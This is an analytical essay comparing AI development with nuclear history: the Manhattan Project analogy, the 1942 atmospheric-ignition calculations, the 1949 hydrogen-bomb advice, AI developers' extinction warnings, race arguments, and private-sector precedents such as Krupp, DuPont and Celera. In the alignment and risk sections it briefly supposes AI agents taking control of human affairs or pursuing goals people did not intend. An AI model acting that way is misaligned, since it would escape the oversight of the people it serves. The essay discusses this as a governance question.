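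Martin and Halina's best argument is that the makers of the bomb had a highly constrained technical problem, whereas AI researchers do not even agree on how they would recognise AGI. On the same day in November 2026, Musk could say that superintelligence had arrived while Wang said it was arriving. People watching the Trinity test could not have disagreed in this way about whether the bomb had worked. Narrower AI projects, such as a system to recognise faces or guide a missile, do have clear tests, but then the Manhattan Project is being compared with one product and not with AI as a whole.

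AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude one transforms its position. The advantage from AI varies by degree, so a country that gets a slightly better model first may gain much less than the United States did in 1945, unless the model can improve itself quickly enough to widen the gap. AI companies can also sell systems that fall well short of AGI and use the revenue to build the next ones, whereas a partly built atomic bomb would have been worthless.

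The experts are also harder to bring together. Many of the physicists who had developed the new science fled Central Europe for the United States in the 1930s, and the war let the government recruit nearly everyone with the relevant skills. AI researchers, by contrast, work for rival organisations. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, adds that the intellectual property and investment are also in private hands, so it is too late for governments to monopolise the technology. Martin and Halina suspect that many people who call for an AI Manhattan Project would be aghast if the government took experts from their jobs and confined them to a remote laboratory. Aschenbrenner is an exception, as he wants extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom for researchers to leave because he thinks nothing weaker would keep superintelligence out of Chinese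 hands.

### Private decisions about a public danger

Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful in one respect, because it draws attention to how much power a few individuals hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch on his own authority. Most Americans tell pollsters this makes them uncomfortable, members of Congress have proposed limits on first use, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Gibbons sees a similar concentration of power at the AI companies, where people such as Altman and Amodei decide whether to release models that could eventually contribute to large-scale harm.

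A nuclear missile does its damage within the hour, on the orders of the person who launched it, whereas a released AI model does damage when other people misuse it, perhaps to develop a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and possibly long after its release. Gibbons quotes two other writers who say that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to releasing such a capability to the public. She wants to give the US government time to prepare for these threats, which is a different aim from the one officials have in mind when they talk about Manhattan Project 2.

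Her comparison also has limits. A chief executive has to obey the law, and the board can dismiss them. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one it has published in full for anyone to download, so the comparison is closest for published models.

The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks the real difference is who owns and finances the work. He made this argument in a *Financial Times* column of 2 October 2026, which Al Bayan published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"). Tooze sees the wartime project as a model of state-run industrial policy. AI, by contrast, grew out of the technology and business of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first paid for it from their large cash reserves, then turned to Wall Street as costs rose. He thinks the threat is unprecedented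 in that a technology with such serious consequences for world politics has private origins.

Tooze acknowledges that private interests played a part in nuclear weapons. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed and the money coming. But they could not develop a new bomb on their own initiative and offer it to the public.

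He also argues that the first atomic bombs are the wrong comparison for talk of human extinction, because they could destroy a city but not a civilisation, and the larger danger came only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. This is right about the weapons of 1945 but less accurate about what people feared, since some of the bomb's designers had already calculated whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

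Tooze's newsletter the next day, *Against historic normalization* (2026), criticised historical analogies in general. He says that people who are uncertain about the future turn to stories whose endings are known and usually comforting. They speak of the Manhattan Project more readily than of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Martin and Halina had similarly complained that the comparison relies on the authority of a famous success. But the comparison doesn't reassure everyone. Tegmark heard it as a threat, and an opinion piece in Common Dreams used the same history to warn that a second such project might lead to global catastrophe.

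Tooze's newsletter also discusses a colleague's observation that cancelling the bomb would not have caused a stock-market crash. A sudden halt to AI spending in 2026 might well cause one, because so much private money now depends on that spending. The colleague's evidence was a social-media post with two charts, which is not enough to show how bad the crash would be. Still, the observation suggests that resistance to stopping, which would have come from inside the government in the 1940s, could now come from anyone with a pension fund.

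### Can anyone "solve" alignment as the Army solved the bomb?

The comparison can also affect how people think about AI safety. Researchers call an AI system aligned when it pursues the goals that people intend it to pursue. A common response to the fear that AI agents might take control of human affairs is that somebody should "solve the alignment problem" for them. Friederich and Dung criticise the assumptions behind this response in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026). They identify five:

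- Alignment is binary, so a system either has it or lacks it.
- It is a natural kind, meaning a real category in the world, as gold is, and not just a convenient label.
- The problem is mainly a technical and scientific one.
- People can realistically solve it.
- Researchers can say clearly what would count as a solution and how to measure it.

Friederich and Dung argue that each of these may be false, and that the framing may lead society to develop and deploy AI faster than is responsible. A system might do what people want in ordinary situations but fail in unusual ones, and people disagree about whose wishes it should follow. No single test could settle either problem in the way that the Trinity test showed that the bomb worked. If people thought of alignment as they do the bomb, a company could announce that it had solved the problem, and the main reason for caution would seem to disappear.

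The forum post *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* makes the related argument that keeping AI systems aligned would be continuous work, because the systems, their surroundings and people will all change. The post supports alignment research and disputes only the idea that the research will one day be finished.

The same difficulty arises for people who want a Manhattan Project for AI safety. *A+AI* discusses a crash programme, under international control, to reduce the threats from AI. To have much effect, the programme would need thousands of researchers, perhaps tens of thousands. Kaushik and Korda (2023) object that so many researchers would have "ten thousand different ideas" of what AI safety means and how to achieve it, whereas everyone at Los Alamos agreed on what a bomb was. *A+AI* does not treat the objection as fatal, but suggests starting smaller because of it.

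Friederich and Dung criticise a way of thinking about alignment that people can share without mentioning the Manhattan Project. Even people who reject Aschenbrenner's plan may imagine alignment as a puzzle that a clever enough team will finish. One could also accept Friederich and Dung's whole argument and still think the government should take over the AI companies.

### What a poor match can still teach

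*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) gives the most careful defence of comparing AI with nuclear technology. Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list, and asks what scholars use the comparison for. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed up their reference lists. She kept 43 works that examine some part of nuclear history or policy to learn about governing AI, and excluded those that don't study a nuclear case in enough depth or don't make recommendations.

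Hatz sorts the 43 into four problem areas, of which the early development of a transformative technology is closest to the Manhattan Project. Here scholars study the years between the discovery of fission and the first attempts at international control. Grace finds that Szilard's efforts to persuade physicists to keep their results secret had limited or ambiguous success at best. Ord considers the Soviet spies and concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety research until just before they reach powerful AI. He thinks the key ideas would leak even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, and rivals would be too close behind to leave much time for safety research.

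Zaidi and Dafoe study the period from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed plans that would normally have sounded naive. One was the Baruch Plan, a US proposal to the United Nations that countries hand control of dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The plan failed. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals would be just as suspicious of an AI treaty that preserved one country's lead.

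The comparison also extends to strategy between rival states. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because most uses of AI are not weapons. Instead, they adapt nuclear ideas to AI. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues rework mutual assured destruction as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from seeking dominance because their rivals could attack their AI infrastructure.

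The works on international institutions often begin with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Most conclude that copying the agency would not work for AI, because software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Several therefore propose tracking advanced chips, which are physical objects whose supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. The remaining works concern domestic safety rules and borrow from nuclear power regulation, where an operator must show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit.

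Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be instructive even where the cases differ. Scholars can use the existing vocabulary of deterrence and stability to say exactly how AI is different. They can also draw warnings from nuclear history, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. And because serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy, equally ambitious proposals for AI become easier to discuss. In her view, learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

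This is a good answer to critics who think listing differences is enough to dismiss an analogy. But Hatz selected works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so it is not surprising that they drew some. Her review shows how scholars use the comparison, but not whether their advice would work. It also covers much more than the Manhattan Project, including reactors, treaties, inspections and Cold War strategy, nearly all of which came after 1945. A reader could therefore accept her findings and still think the wartime project is a bad model for building AI.

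### What survives

The comparison fails on most important points as a description of how companies were building AI in 2026. They had no single client, no agreed deliverable and no test that would settle whether they had succeeded. AI development is similar in scale to the Manhattan Project, but also to the building of railways and electric power. The comparison makes more sense as a proposal, because a government could choose to merge the laboratories and impose secrecy. Its supporters would then have to say what the project should deliver and how anyone would know when to stop.

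Aschenbrenner's account of 1939 to 1941 is also useful because it shows that a government can ignore a few alarmed experts for two years and then commit itself almost at once. One case is not enough to estimate how likely this is to happen with AI, but it is a reason not to assume that the present arrangement of private companies and light government involvement is permanent.

Martin and Halina accept that the two cases are strongly alike in one way, which is that technical experts are good at creating a technology but often have little say in how others use it. Their example is the Franck Report of June 1945, in which a group of scientists at the University of Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon of war, but the government did so anyway. The scientists also foresaw much of what followed, including an arms race and the difficulty of international control.

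Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, from December 2026, draws nearly the opposite lesson, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. The two lessons fit different stages of the bomb's development. Szilard helped get the president's attention in 1939, when the government knew little about fission and depended on a few physicists to explain it. By the summer of 1945 the Army had the bombs and no longer needed the scientists' consent. If AI follows a similar course, its developers have the most influence while governments still depend on them. Unlike the Chicago scientists, the heads of AI companies can also hold back a product on their own authority.

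## Have developers warned before that their own work could end humanity?

Physicists who built the atomic bomb considered at least twice in the 1940s whether nuclear weapons might end human life. In 1942 some of them worried that a single explosion could set fire to the air, which was a question they could settle by calculation. In 1949 several of them advised the US government against building the hydrogen bomb, partly because they thought it would threaten the human race. That was a political question, and President Truman rejected their advice.

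### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

At a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942, physicists discussed whether the heat of a fission bomb could make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release energy. Edward Teller, later the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, asked whether the same heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) reproduces a 1991 interview in which Hans Bethe, who went on to head the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what followed. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found that igniting the air was "just incredibly unlikely".

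The fullest early account of the argument is a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after the Trinity test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the physics, which comes down to comparing two rates:

1. Air is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that fuse can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, but both carry a positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse only at enormous temperatures.
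2. For the burning to spread, each newly heated region of air has to gain more energy from fusion than it loses. Otherwise it goes out, like a fire in damp wood.
3. The fragments from each fusion heat the nuclei around them, which in turn heat the electrons. Hot electrons give off X-rays, and because air is transparent to X-rays, that energy escapes.
4. The physicists calculated the gain and the loss over a wide range of temperatures. The loss was always larger.

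They called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor". It shrank as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). They deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, which made the margin for the survival of life on Earth look thinner. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react about as often as their size allowed, and that all 17.7 MeV would stay in the air.

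No bomb could have produced the dangerous temperature anyway. It would have had to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, which they estimated would require completely fissioning some 1,500 tonnes of bomb material. The Trinity bomb fissioned little more than a kilogram. X-rays escaping a ball of that size would also collide with electrons and carry off still more energy.

Even so, the report ended by calling for more work, because the argument was complicated and rested on few experiments. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure this in the early 1950s. Wiescher and Langanke report that Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who took the measurements, was not told what they were for. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the Los Alamos group had assumed. One of the physicists behind the early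 estimates told Web of Stories that this result and later calculations had changed their assessment of the risk from "one in a million" to "none at all". In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, worked out what it would take to ignite the oceans. Sea water would need twenty times as much deuterium as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded about 50 megatons.

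### Compton's "three in a million"

The best-known figure for this risk comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. She also quoted him as saying that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

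The number became part of a public dispute in 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote. He told Horgan that Compton had gone on worrying because he had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. Horgan gives the number as one in three million, a ninth of the figure Buck printed.

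Bethe is probably right that no calculation produced the figure of three in a million. The method used in LA-602 compares gains with losses and doesn't yield a probability. It is also suspicious that the calculated chance fell just below Compton's limit. The limit itself may still be real, since a laboratory director could well have decided in 1942, before he had seen good calculations, how much risk he would accept.

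A limit of three in a million on the chance of killing everyone is not absurd. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1942, so the expected loss at that limit was roughly 7,000 of the people then alive. That is far fewer than the tens of millions who died in the war, though it leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". These advisers, the General Advisory Committee chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. Glenn Seaborg was in Europe, and none of the other eight members endorsed the plan (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

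They supported other work on nuclear weapons, and the same report recommended looking at ways to make more bomb material and intensifying work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. They thought an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a working Super within five years. They were alarmed by how powerful it could be. Once the designers could ignite the deuterium, they could make the explosion bigger by adding more, and deuterium was cheap. A bomb that an aircraft could carry might be hundreds of times as powerful as the atomic bombs of the day, and one delivered by ship would have no technical limit on its power.

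Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed a majority statement that "a super bomb should never be produced". They thought it might become a weapon of genocide and that its dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They also worried about the worldwide effects of radioactivity from even a few explosions. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote separately and in stronger moral terms, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But their proposal was less absolute. They wanted the president to declare it wrong to begin such a programme and to invite other countries to pledge with the United States not to build the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

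Oppenheimer later qualified the word "never". At his security hearing in 1954, in an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he agreed that the majority had opposed the whole programme, not just a crash programme. But he said the committee had told the commission that it could not oppose the programme unconditionally and permanently.

The commissioners were divided, with Lewis Strauss among the supporters of the hydrogen bomb. In their memorandum, published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they conceded that the problem could not "be finally resolved within the Commission". Truman decided to proceed on 31 January 1950, after a short meeting with the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman. By the usual account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that the United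 States therefore had no choice. American scientists tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, with a yield of about 10 megatons. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion fuel in August 1953 and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

The advisers of 1949 are in some ways a poor match for the heads of AI companies. Several had built the atomic bomb, but they were now advising a government and did not run the programme they opposed. Their case was also easier to make because they knew of no peaceful use for the Super, whereas refusing to build advanced AI could mean giving up new medicines or coding assistants. The molecular biologists who held off certain gene-splicing experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference are a closer match in these respects, because they were restraining their own promising research.

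### What AI developers have said

Some AI developers warned of extinction before their companies had products. In 2011 an interviewer asked Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind the year before, how likely badly made AI was to have extremely bad consequences. Legg put the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

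The best-known warning came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it for OpenAI, Demis Hassabis for Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei for Anthropic, along with hundreds of academics. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not sign. The statement gave no probability or date and committed its signatories to nothing, so a sceptic could say it proves little by itself. It is still remarkable that the heads of three of the leading developers signed it, since no electricity company ever gave a comparable warning about its power stations.

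Some developers have since given figures. Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". This could include an AI-assisted dictatorship or an attack that killed millions but left most people alive, though people often repeat the figure as a 25% chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was more specific, putting the chance of AI killing humans within a decade at over 10%.

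Jacob Coxon acted on a similar fear. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon, also a researcher at Anthropic, had quit before his equity vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. Giving up equity is good evidence that he meant what he said, because someone who didn't mean it would have little reason to give up the money. It doesn't show that he was right. Nor does it show that colleagues who stayed were insincere, since a person who believes in a 10% risk might stay to reduce it.

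### A calculated limit and a personal estimate

Three in a million is 0.0003%. If Hubinger meant the death of all or nearly all humans, his 10% is about 33,000 times Compton's reported limit. Less worried forecasters also give estimates far above that limit. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

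| Figure | What it refers to | Multiple of Compton's reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003% | The most risk of destroying the Earth that Compton would accept, according to Buck | 1 |
| 0.38% | Extinction from AI by 2100, median superforecaster, 2022 | about 1,300 |
| 3% | Extinction from AI by 2100, median AI specialist, 2022 | 10,000 |
| Over 10% | AI killing humans within a decade, Hubinger | over 33,000 |
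| 25% | Things going "really, really badly", Amodei | Not comparable |

Compton's figure was a limit on acceptable risk and Hubinger's is an estimate of actual risk, so comparing them does not show that AI is 33,000 times as dangerous as the Trinity test. For Trinity, the estimate comparable to Hubinger's is the chance that the test would ignite the atmosphere, which the physicists put at effectively zero.

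Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also reached their answer differently. They wrote down every quantity in their argument, so another physicist could check each one and point to the line where any mistake occurred. When they did not know how readily nitrogen fused, they used a value that was too high, and a laboratory later measured the real one.

Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief. It combines judgements about how soon very capable AI will arrive, whether it will pursue goals that people did not intend, and whether anyone could stop it. Nobody can look these up, so two people can read the same research and arrive at 1% and 50% without either making an identifiable error. The superforecasters and specialists of 2022 spent months exchanging arguments and still differed by a factor of eight. Experience may not settle the matter either, because humanity's survival over the next ten years would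 be consistent with a 10% risk.

Physical calculations can also be wrong, sometimes badly. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, had warned Bethe in 1946 that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what happens far into new territory. A careful person in 1945 would therefore have put the chance of ignition above zero, in case the argument contained a mistake. But that doubt is much smaller than the doubt about AI, where there is no comparable argument to check.

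The AI warnings are better compared with the first weeks of the 1942 worry that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, after Teller raised it but before Bethe did his calculation. Anyone asked for a probability then would have had to guess, but ignoring that guess would have been reckless. The physicists could soon replace guesses with calculations because they had a theory of nuclear reactions. AI researchers have no such theory of what a superintelligent system would do, so they may be guessing for a long time while companies keep building. Compton, if Buck reported him correctly, had decided on a level of risk at which he would stop, but the 2023 statement signed by company heads includes no such level.

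### "If we don't, someone else will"

Developers who believe these warnings usually give two reasons for continuing the work, that someone else will build the technology anyway and that it had better be them. Teller used a version of the first in October 1945, when he told Fermi that if the hydrogen bomb was possible it was "out of our powers to prevent it", and that scientists could only delay it by some years. Altman used both in his 2015 email to Elon Musk proposing a Manhattan Project for AI. He thought humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Anthropic describes its strategy in similar terms, as a bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the front.

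The argument makes sense only if a less careful rival is likely enough to build the system anyway. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careful developer would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one 20%. If the careless developer is certain to build the system unless the careful one does so first, the careful developer halves the risk by going ahead. But if the careless developer has only a 40% chance of succeeding, staying out leaves a risk of 8% (40% of 20%), which is lower than the 10% from going ahead. With these numbers, the careful developer should build only if the rival is more likely than not to succeed.

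The example also assumes that the careful developer replaces the careless one. If both build the technology and the dangers are independent, the total risk rises to 28%, since the chance of escaping both is 90% of 80%, or 72%. Altman wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first, but in 2026 Google and OpenAI were both building frontier AI, and so was Anthropic, founded by people who had left OpenAI.

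Anthropic could reply that a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals safer too, by publishing safety methods and showing governments what to require. That is possible, and a large enough effect would rescue the argument. In the example, the newcomer would have to cut the rival's risk from 20% to about 11% for its arrival to leave the world no worse off. It is very hard to tell whether any AI company has had that much influence, and the people best placed to judge usually have a financial interest in the answer.

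The nuclear cases give the argument mixed support. The Allies could not have known in 1942 that Germany had given up on a crash programme, and they were right to worry. But the work continued after they learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb, and Joseph Rotblat was one of the few who left. A project may continue for reasons other than the one that started it.

The Soviet Union really was a rival in developing the hydrogen bomb. Its physicists had been working on one since 1948, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design it, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or as weakness. This counts heavily against the majority's hope that the United States could set an example. But they also argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Russians from developing one, and that if the Russians ever used theirs, America's large stock of atomic bombs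 would be enough to retaliate. Sakharov's account does not answer that argument, because possible Soviet success was a reason to build the weapon only if having it would help.

A rough calculation suggests that waiting would not have been very dangerous. The United States took 33 months from Truman's decision to its first test. Had it started only after the Soviet test of August 1953, and worked at the same speed, it would have had a hydrogen device by about May 1956, six months after the Soviet Union's full hydrogen bomb. In the meantime it would have had a large stock of atomic bombs. This assumes that Soviet scientists would have kept to the same timetable without an American programme to respond to. It also assumes that the United States would have detected the Soviet test, as Fermi and Rabi expected. Another country's aircraft could not detect an AI company training a new model.

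The argument also depends on what kind of disaster people fear. A country can reasonably prefer to hold a weapon itself if the danger is that an enemy will use it, but who builds the weapon matters much less if the danger is an accident that kills everyone. Compton recognised this in his remark about the Nazis, which Nautilus also recounts. He meant that he would rather lose the war than take more than a tiny risk of igniting the air, which would have burned regardless of who built the bomb.

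AI developers fear both misuse and accidents, and they sometimes cite the risk of misuse to justify risking an accident. The possibility that an authoritarian government could control a superintelligence is a good reason to want democracies to lead, but a much weaker reason to accept a large risk that nobody could control it. "Better us than them" is a good response to that second risk only if the developers making the argument would be substantially less likely than their rivals to lose control, and would remain so under competitive pressure. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down implies that one careful company cannot manage this risk alone.

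### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

Critics also complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on an earlier paper about the dangers of language models replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks. They pointed instead to the exploitation of workers, the large-scale taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also thought such warnings flattered the technology by implying that it was extremely powerful.

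The suspicion about motives is reasonable, because a sincere warning can also be good advertising. But a commercial motive does not explain why Legg gave his estimate in 2011, when DeepMind had nothing to sell, or why Coxon gave up equity.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, showing some of them news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe and others headlines about bias, misinformation or the benefits of AI. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public opinion, but weaker evidence about legislators and grant-makers, who have limited time and money and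 may have to choose which risks to address.

Bethe made a related complaint about Dudley's article. He agreed with Dudley that there must not be a nuclear war, but thought it "totally unnecessary" to add an untrue reason to the many good ones. A false alarm about the atmosphere could only discredit the real case against nuclear weapons. Bethe had good reason to be blunt because he and his colleagues had done the calculation. Critics of AI warnings may be right about extinction, but neither they nor the people issuing the warnings have such a calculation.

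## Have private companies led and paid for such an effort before?

The physicists who argued over the hydrogen bomb were advising a government, whereas the people who now warn about AI mostly run or work for private companies funded by investors and customers. Private companies have led dangerous work before, most clearly in the arms industry before 1914. They have also paid for investment booms that were larger relative to the economy than today's, such as Britain's railways in the 1840s. Cases in which private companies both led dangerous work and paid for it on such a scale are much harder to find.

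### The arms makers before 1914

Krupp in Germany and Armstrong and Vickers in Britain designed heavy weapons, built factories to make them and looked for buyers. William Armstrong developed a new kind of field gun in the 1850s on his own initiative and gave the British government the patents. When the government stopped buying his guns a few years later, his firm turned to foreign customers.

These companies had a good deal of freedom, but nearly all their weapons customers were governments. The British army and navy usually invited tenders from official lists of firms that could meet their requirements, according to *Armaments Firms, the State*, a study of British arms buying. A place on the list could also matter for foreign orders. An MP suggested that Coventry Ordnance Works, a smaller arms maker, had missed a Japanese order for 12-inch guns because it was not on the Admiralty's list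 (Hansard, 1909). The Admiralty and the big firms worked together more and more closely before the war, according to the same study, which disputes the idea that the state could simply dictate terms as the dominant buyer. Closer cooperation is plausible, since very few companies could build a battleship's guns.

### The Mulliner affair

In May 1906 Herbert Mulliner, who managed Coventry Ordnance Works, warned the Admiralty that Krupp was greatly expanding its capacity to make heavy guns and their mountings. The guns and turrets of a modern battleship took longer to build than the hull, so Krupp's capacity limited how fast Germany could build a fleet.

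Mulliner stood to gain from causing alarm. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, an account critical of the arms trade, says his company had invested in a large gun factory that stood idle while orders went to Vickers and Armstrong. He kept up his campaign for three years, and on 3 March 1909 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, met him at Downing Street. Ten days later the government published plans to raise naval spending by £2.8 million and build four dreadnoughts, the newest and largest type of battleship, and possibly four more. Parliament approved the extra four in July.

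By then Britain was in a panic over reports that Germany had secretly ordered battleships ahead of its published programme. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. It now thought Germany would probably have 17 by then and could have 21, while Britain would have 18.

*Arming All Sides* attributes much of this to Mulliner. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, gives him a far smaller part. Seligmann's evidence is better because he works from the Admiralty's own papers. One senior officer wrote on Mulliner's 1906 letter that confirmation "from an unprejudiced source is desirable". Another later noted that the Admiralty had known about Krupp's expansion since 1905. Britain's naval attaché in Berlin was reporting early battleship orders by October 1908, more than four months before Mulliner went to Downing Street.

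But the Admiralty still depended on arms companies. It had only £500 a year for secret service work, and it turned to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who was now an executive at Vickers, to confirm the attaché's reports. In February 1909 the Schichau shipyard in Danzig refused to let Dawson in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a battleship whose contract was not due until April. Dawson seems to have been a careful observer, but Vickers, like Coventry, stood to gain from a bigger navy.

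The reports were largely accurate about what German factories were doing, but people drew the wrong conclusions from them. A company can be right about a rival's capacity without being a reliable guide to how the rival plans to use it. Germany did not finish its ships early, and Arming All Sides says that naval records later showed it had only nine dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912. The previous attaché, Philip Dumas, later wrote that he had told the Admiralty in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early almost entirely to avoid laying off shipyard workers.

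Mulliner's company did not profit at once. In July 1909 an MP complained in Parliament that the firm had no orders for heavy mountings and that valuable plant was idle (Hansard). On the day Parliament approved the extra dreadnoughts, the navy minister, Reginald McKenna, said that he had asked the firm to tender but would place no order until he reviewed its prices (Hansard, 26 July). Mulliner lost his job and attacked the government in the newspapers. The Spectator (1910) reported that McKenna called his charges absurd and insisted that the Coventry works were excellent contractors. The firm received large orders after a rear admiral replaced Mulliner. Arms makers could lobby ministers and even supply them with intelligence, but the government still decided which firms to pay.

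### DuPont's dollar

Private companies had a much smaller role in leading and funding the Manhattan Project. In late 1942 General Groves asked the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plants that would make plutonium. DuPont was reluctant because it had no experience of nuclear work, and because critics had called it a "merchant of death" in the 1930s, when a Senate committee investigated the arms industry's profits from the First World War. It agreed on condition that the government cover its costs and protect it against liability. It accepted a fee of only one dollar and gave up any claim to patents.

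DuPont's engineers had real influence over how the work was done. They built the first large reactor at Hanford with room for about 500 more fuel tubes than the physicists had asked for, in case the calculations were wrong. In September 1944 the reactor shut down soon after starting, because one of the products of fission was absorbing the neutrons that kept the reaction going. The operators overcame the problem by loading the spare tubes with uranium. Without the spare tubes, the plutonium would probably have come much later.

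But DuPont had no say in what the plutonium was for, and it handed Hanford over to General Electric in 1946. Its one-dollar fee also gave it no reason to seek a second bomb project. A government could offer today's AI developers the same terms, but their owners would have far more to give up. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at about $1.1 trillion at its November 2026 share offering price.

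### The genome race

The race to sequence the human genome is a closer match for the AI companies' commercial motives. The Human Genome Project began in 1990, funded mostly by the US government and, in Britain, by the Wellcome Trust, a charity. Its scientists planned to read the full sequence of human DNA by 2005 for about $3 billion. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and a leading maker of sequencing machines announced a company, soon named Celera, to do the same in three years for about a tenth of the cost.

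Celera planned to sell access to its data. The public scientists had agreed to release theirs within a day, so Celera could use their results but they could not freely use Celera's. The public scientists responded by speeding up and aiming for a rough draft first. In March 2000 President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said that the raw sequence should be freely available to scientists, and Celera's shares fell sharply. The race ended in what was in effect a negotiated tie that June, when Clinton announced a draft at the White House with the leaders of both teams beside him.

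The US government had power over Celera because it funded a competitor that gave away what Celera was trying to sell. It did not own the company or have to approve its work. Within a few years Celera had abandoned its database business, and in 2005 it released its data to the public. Its temporary control of some genes still seems to have done harm. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams estimated that genes Celera had sequenced first, and protected for up to two years, later attracted 20% to 30% less research and product development than comparable genes.

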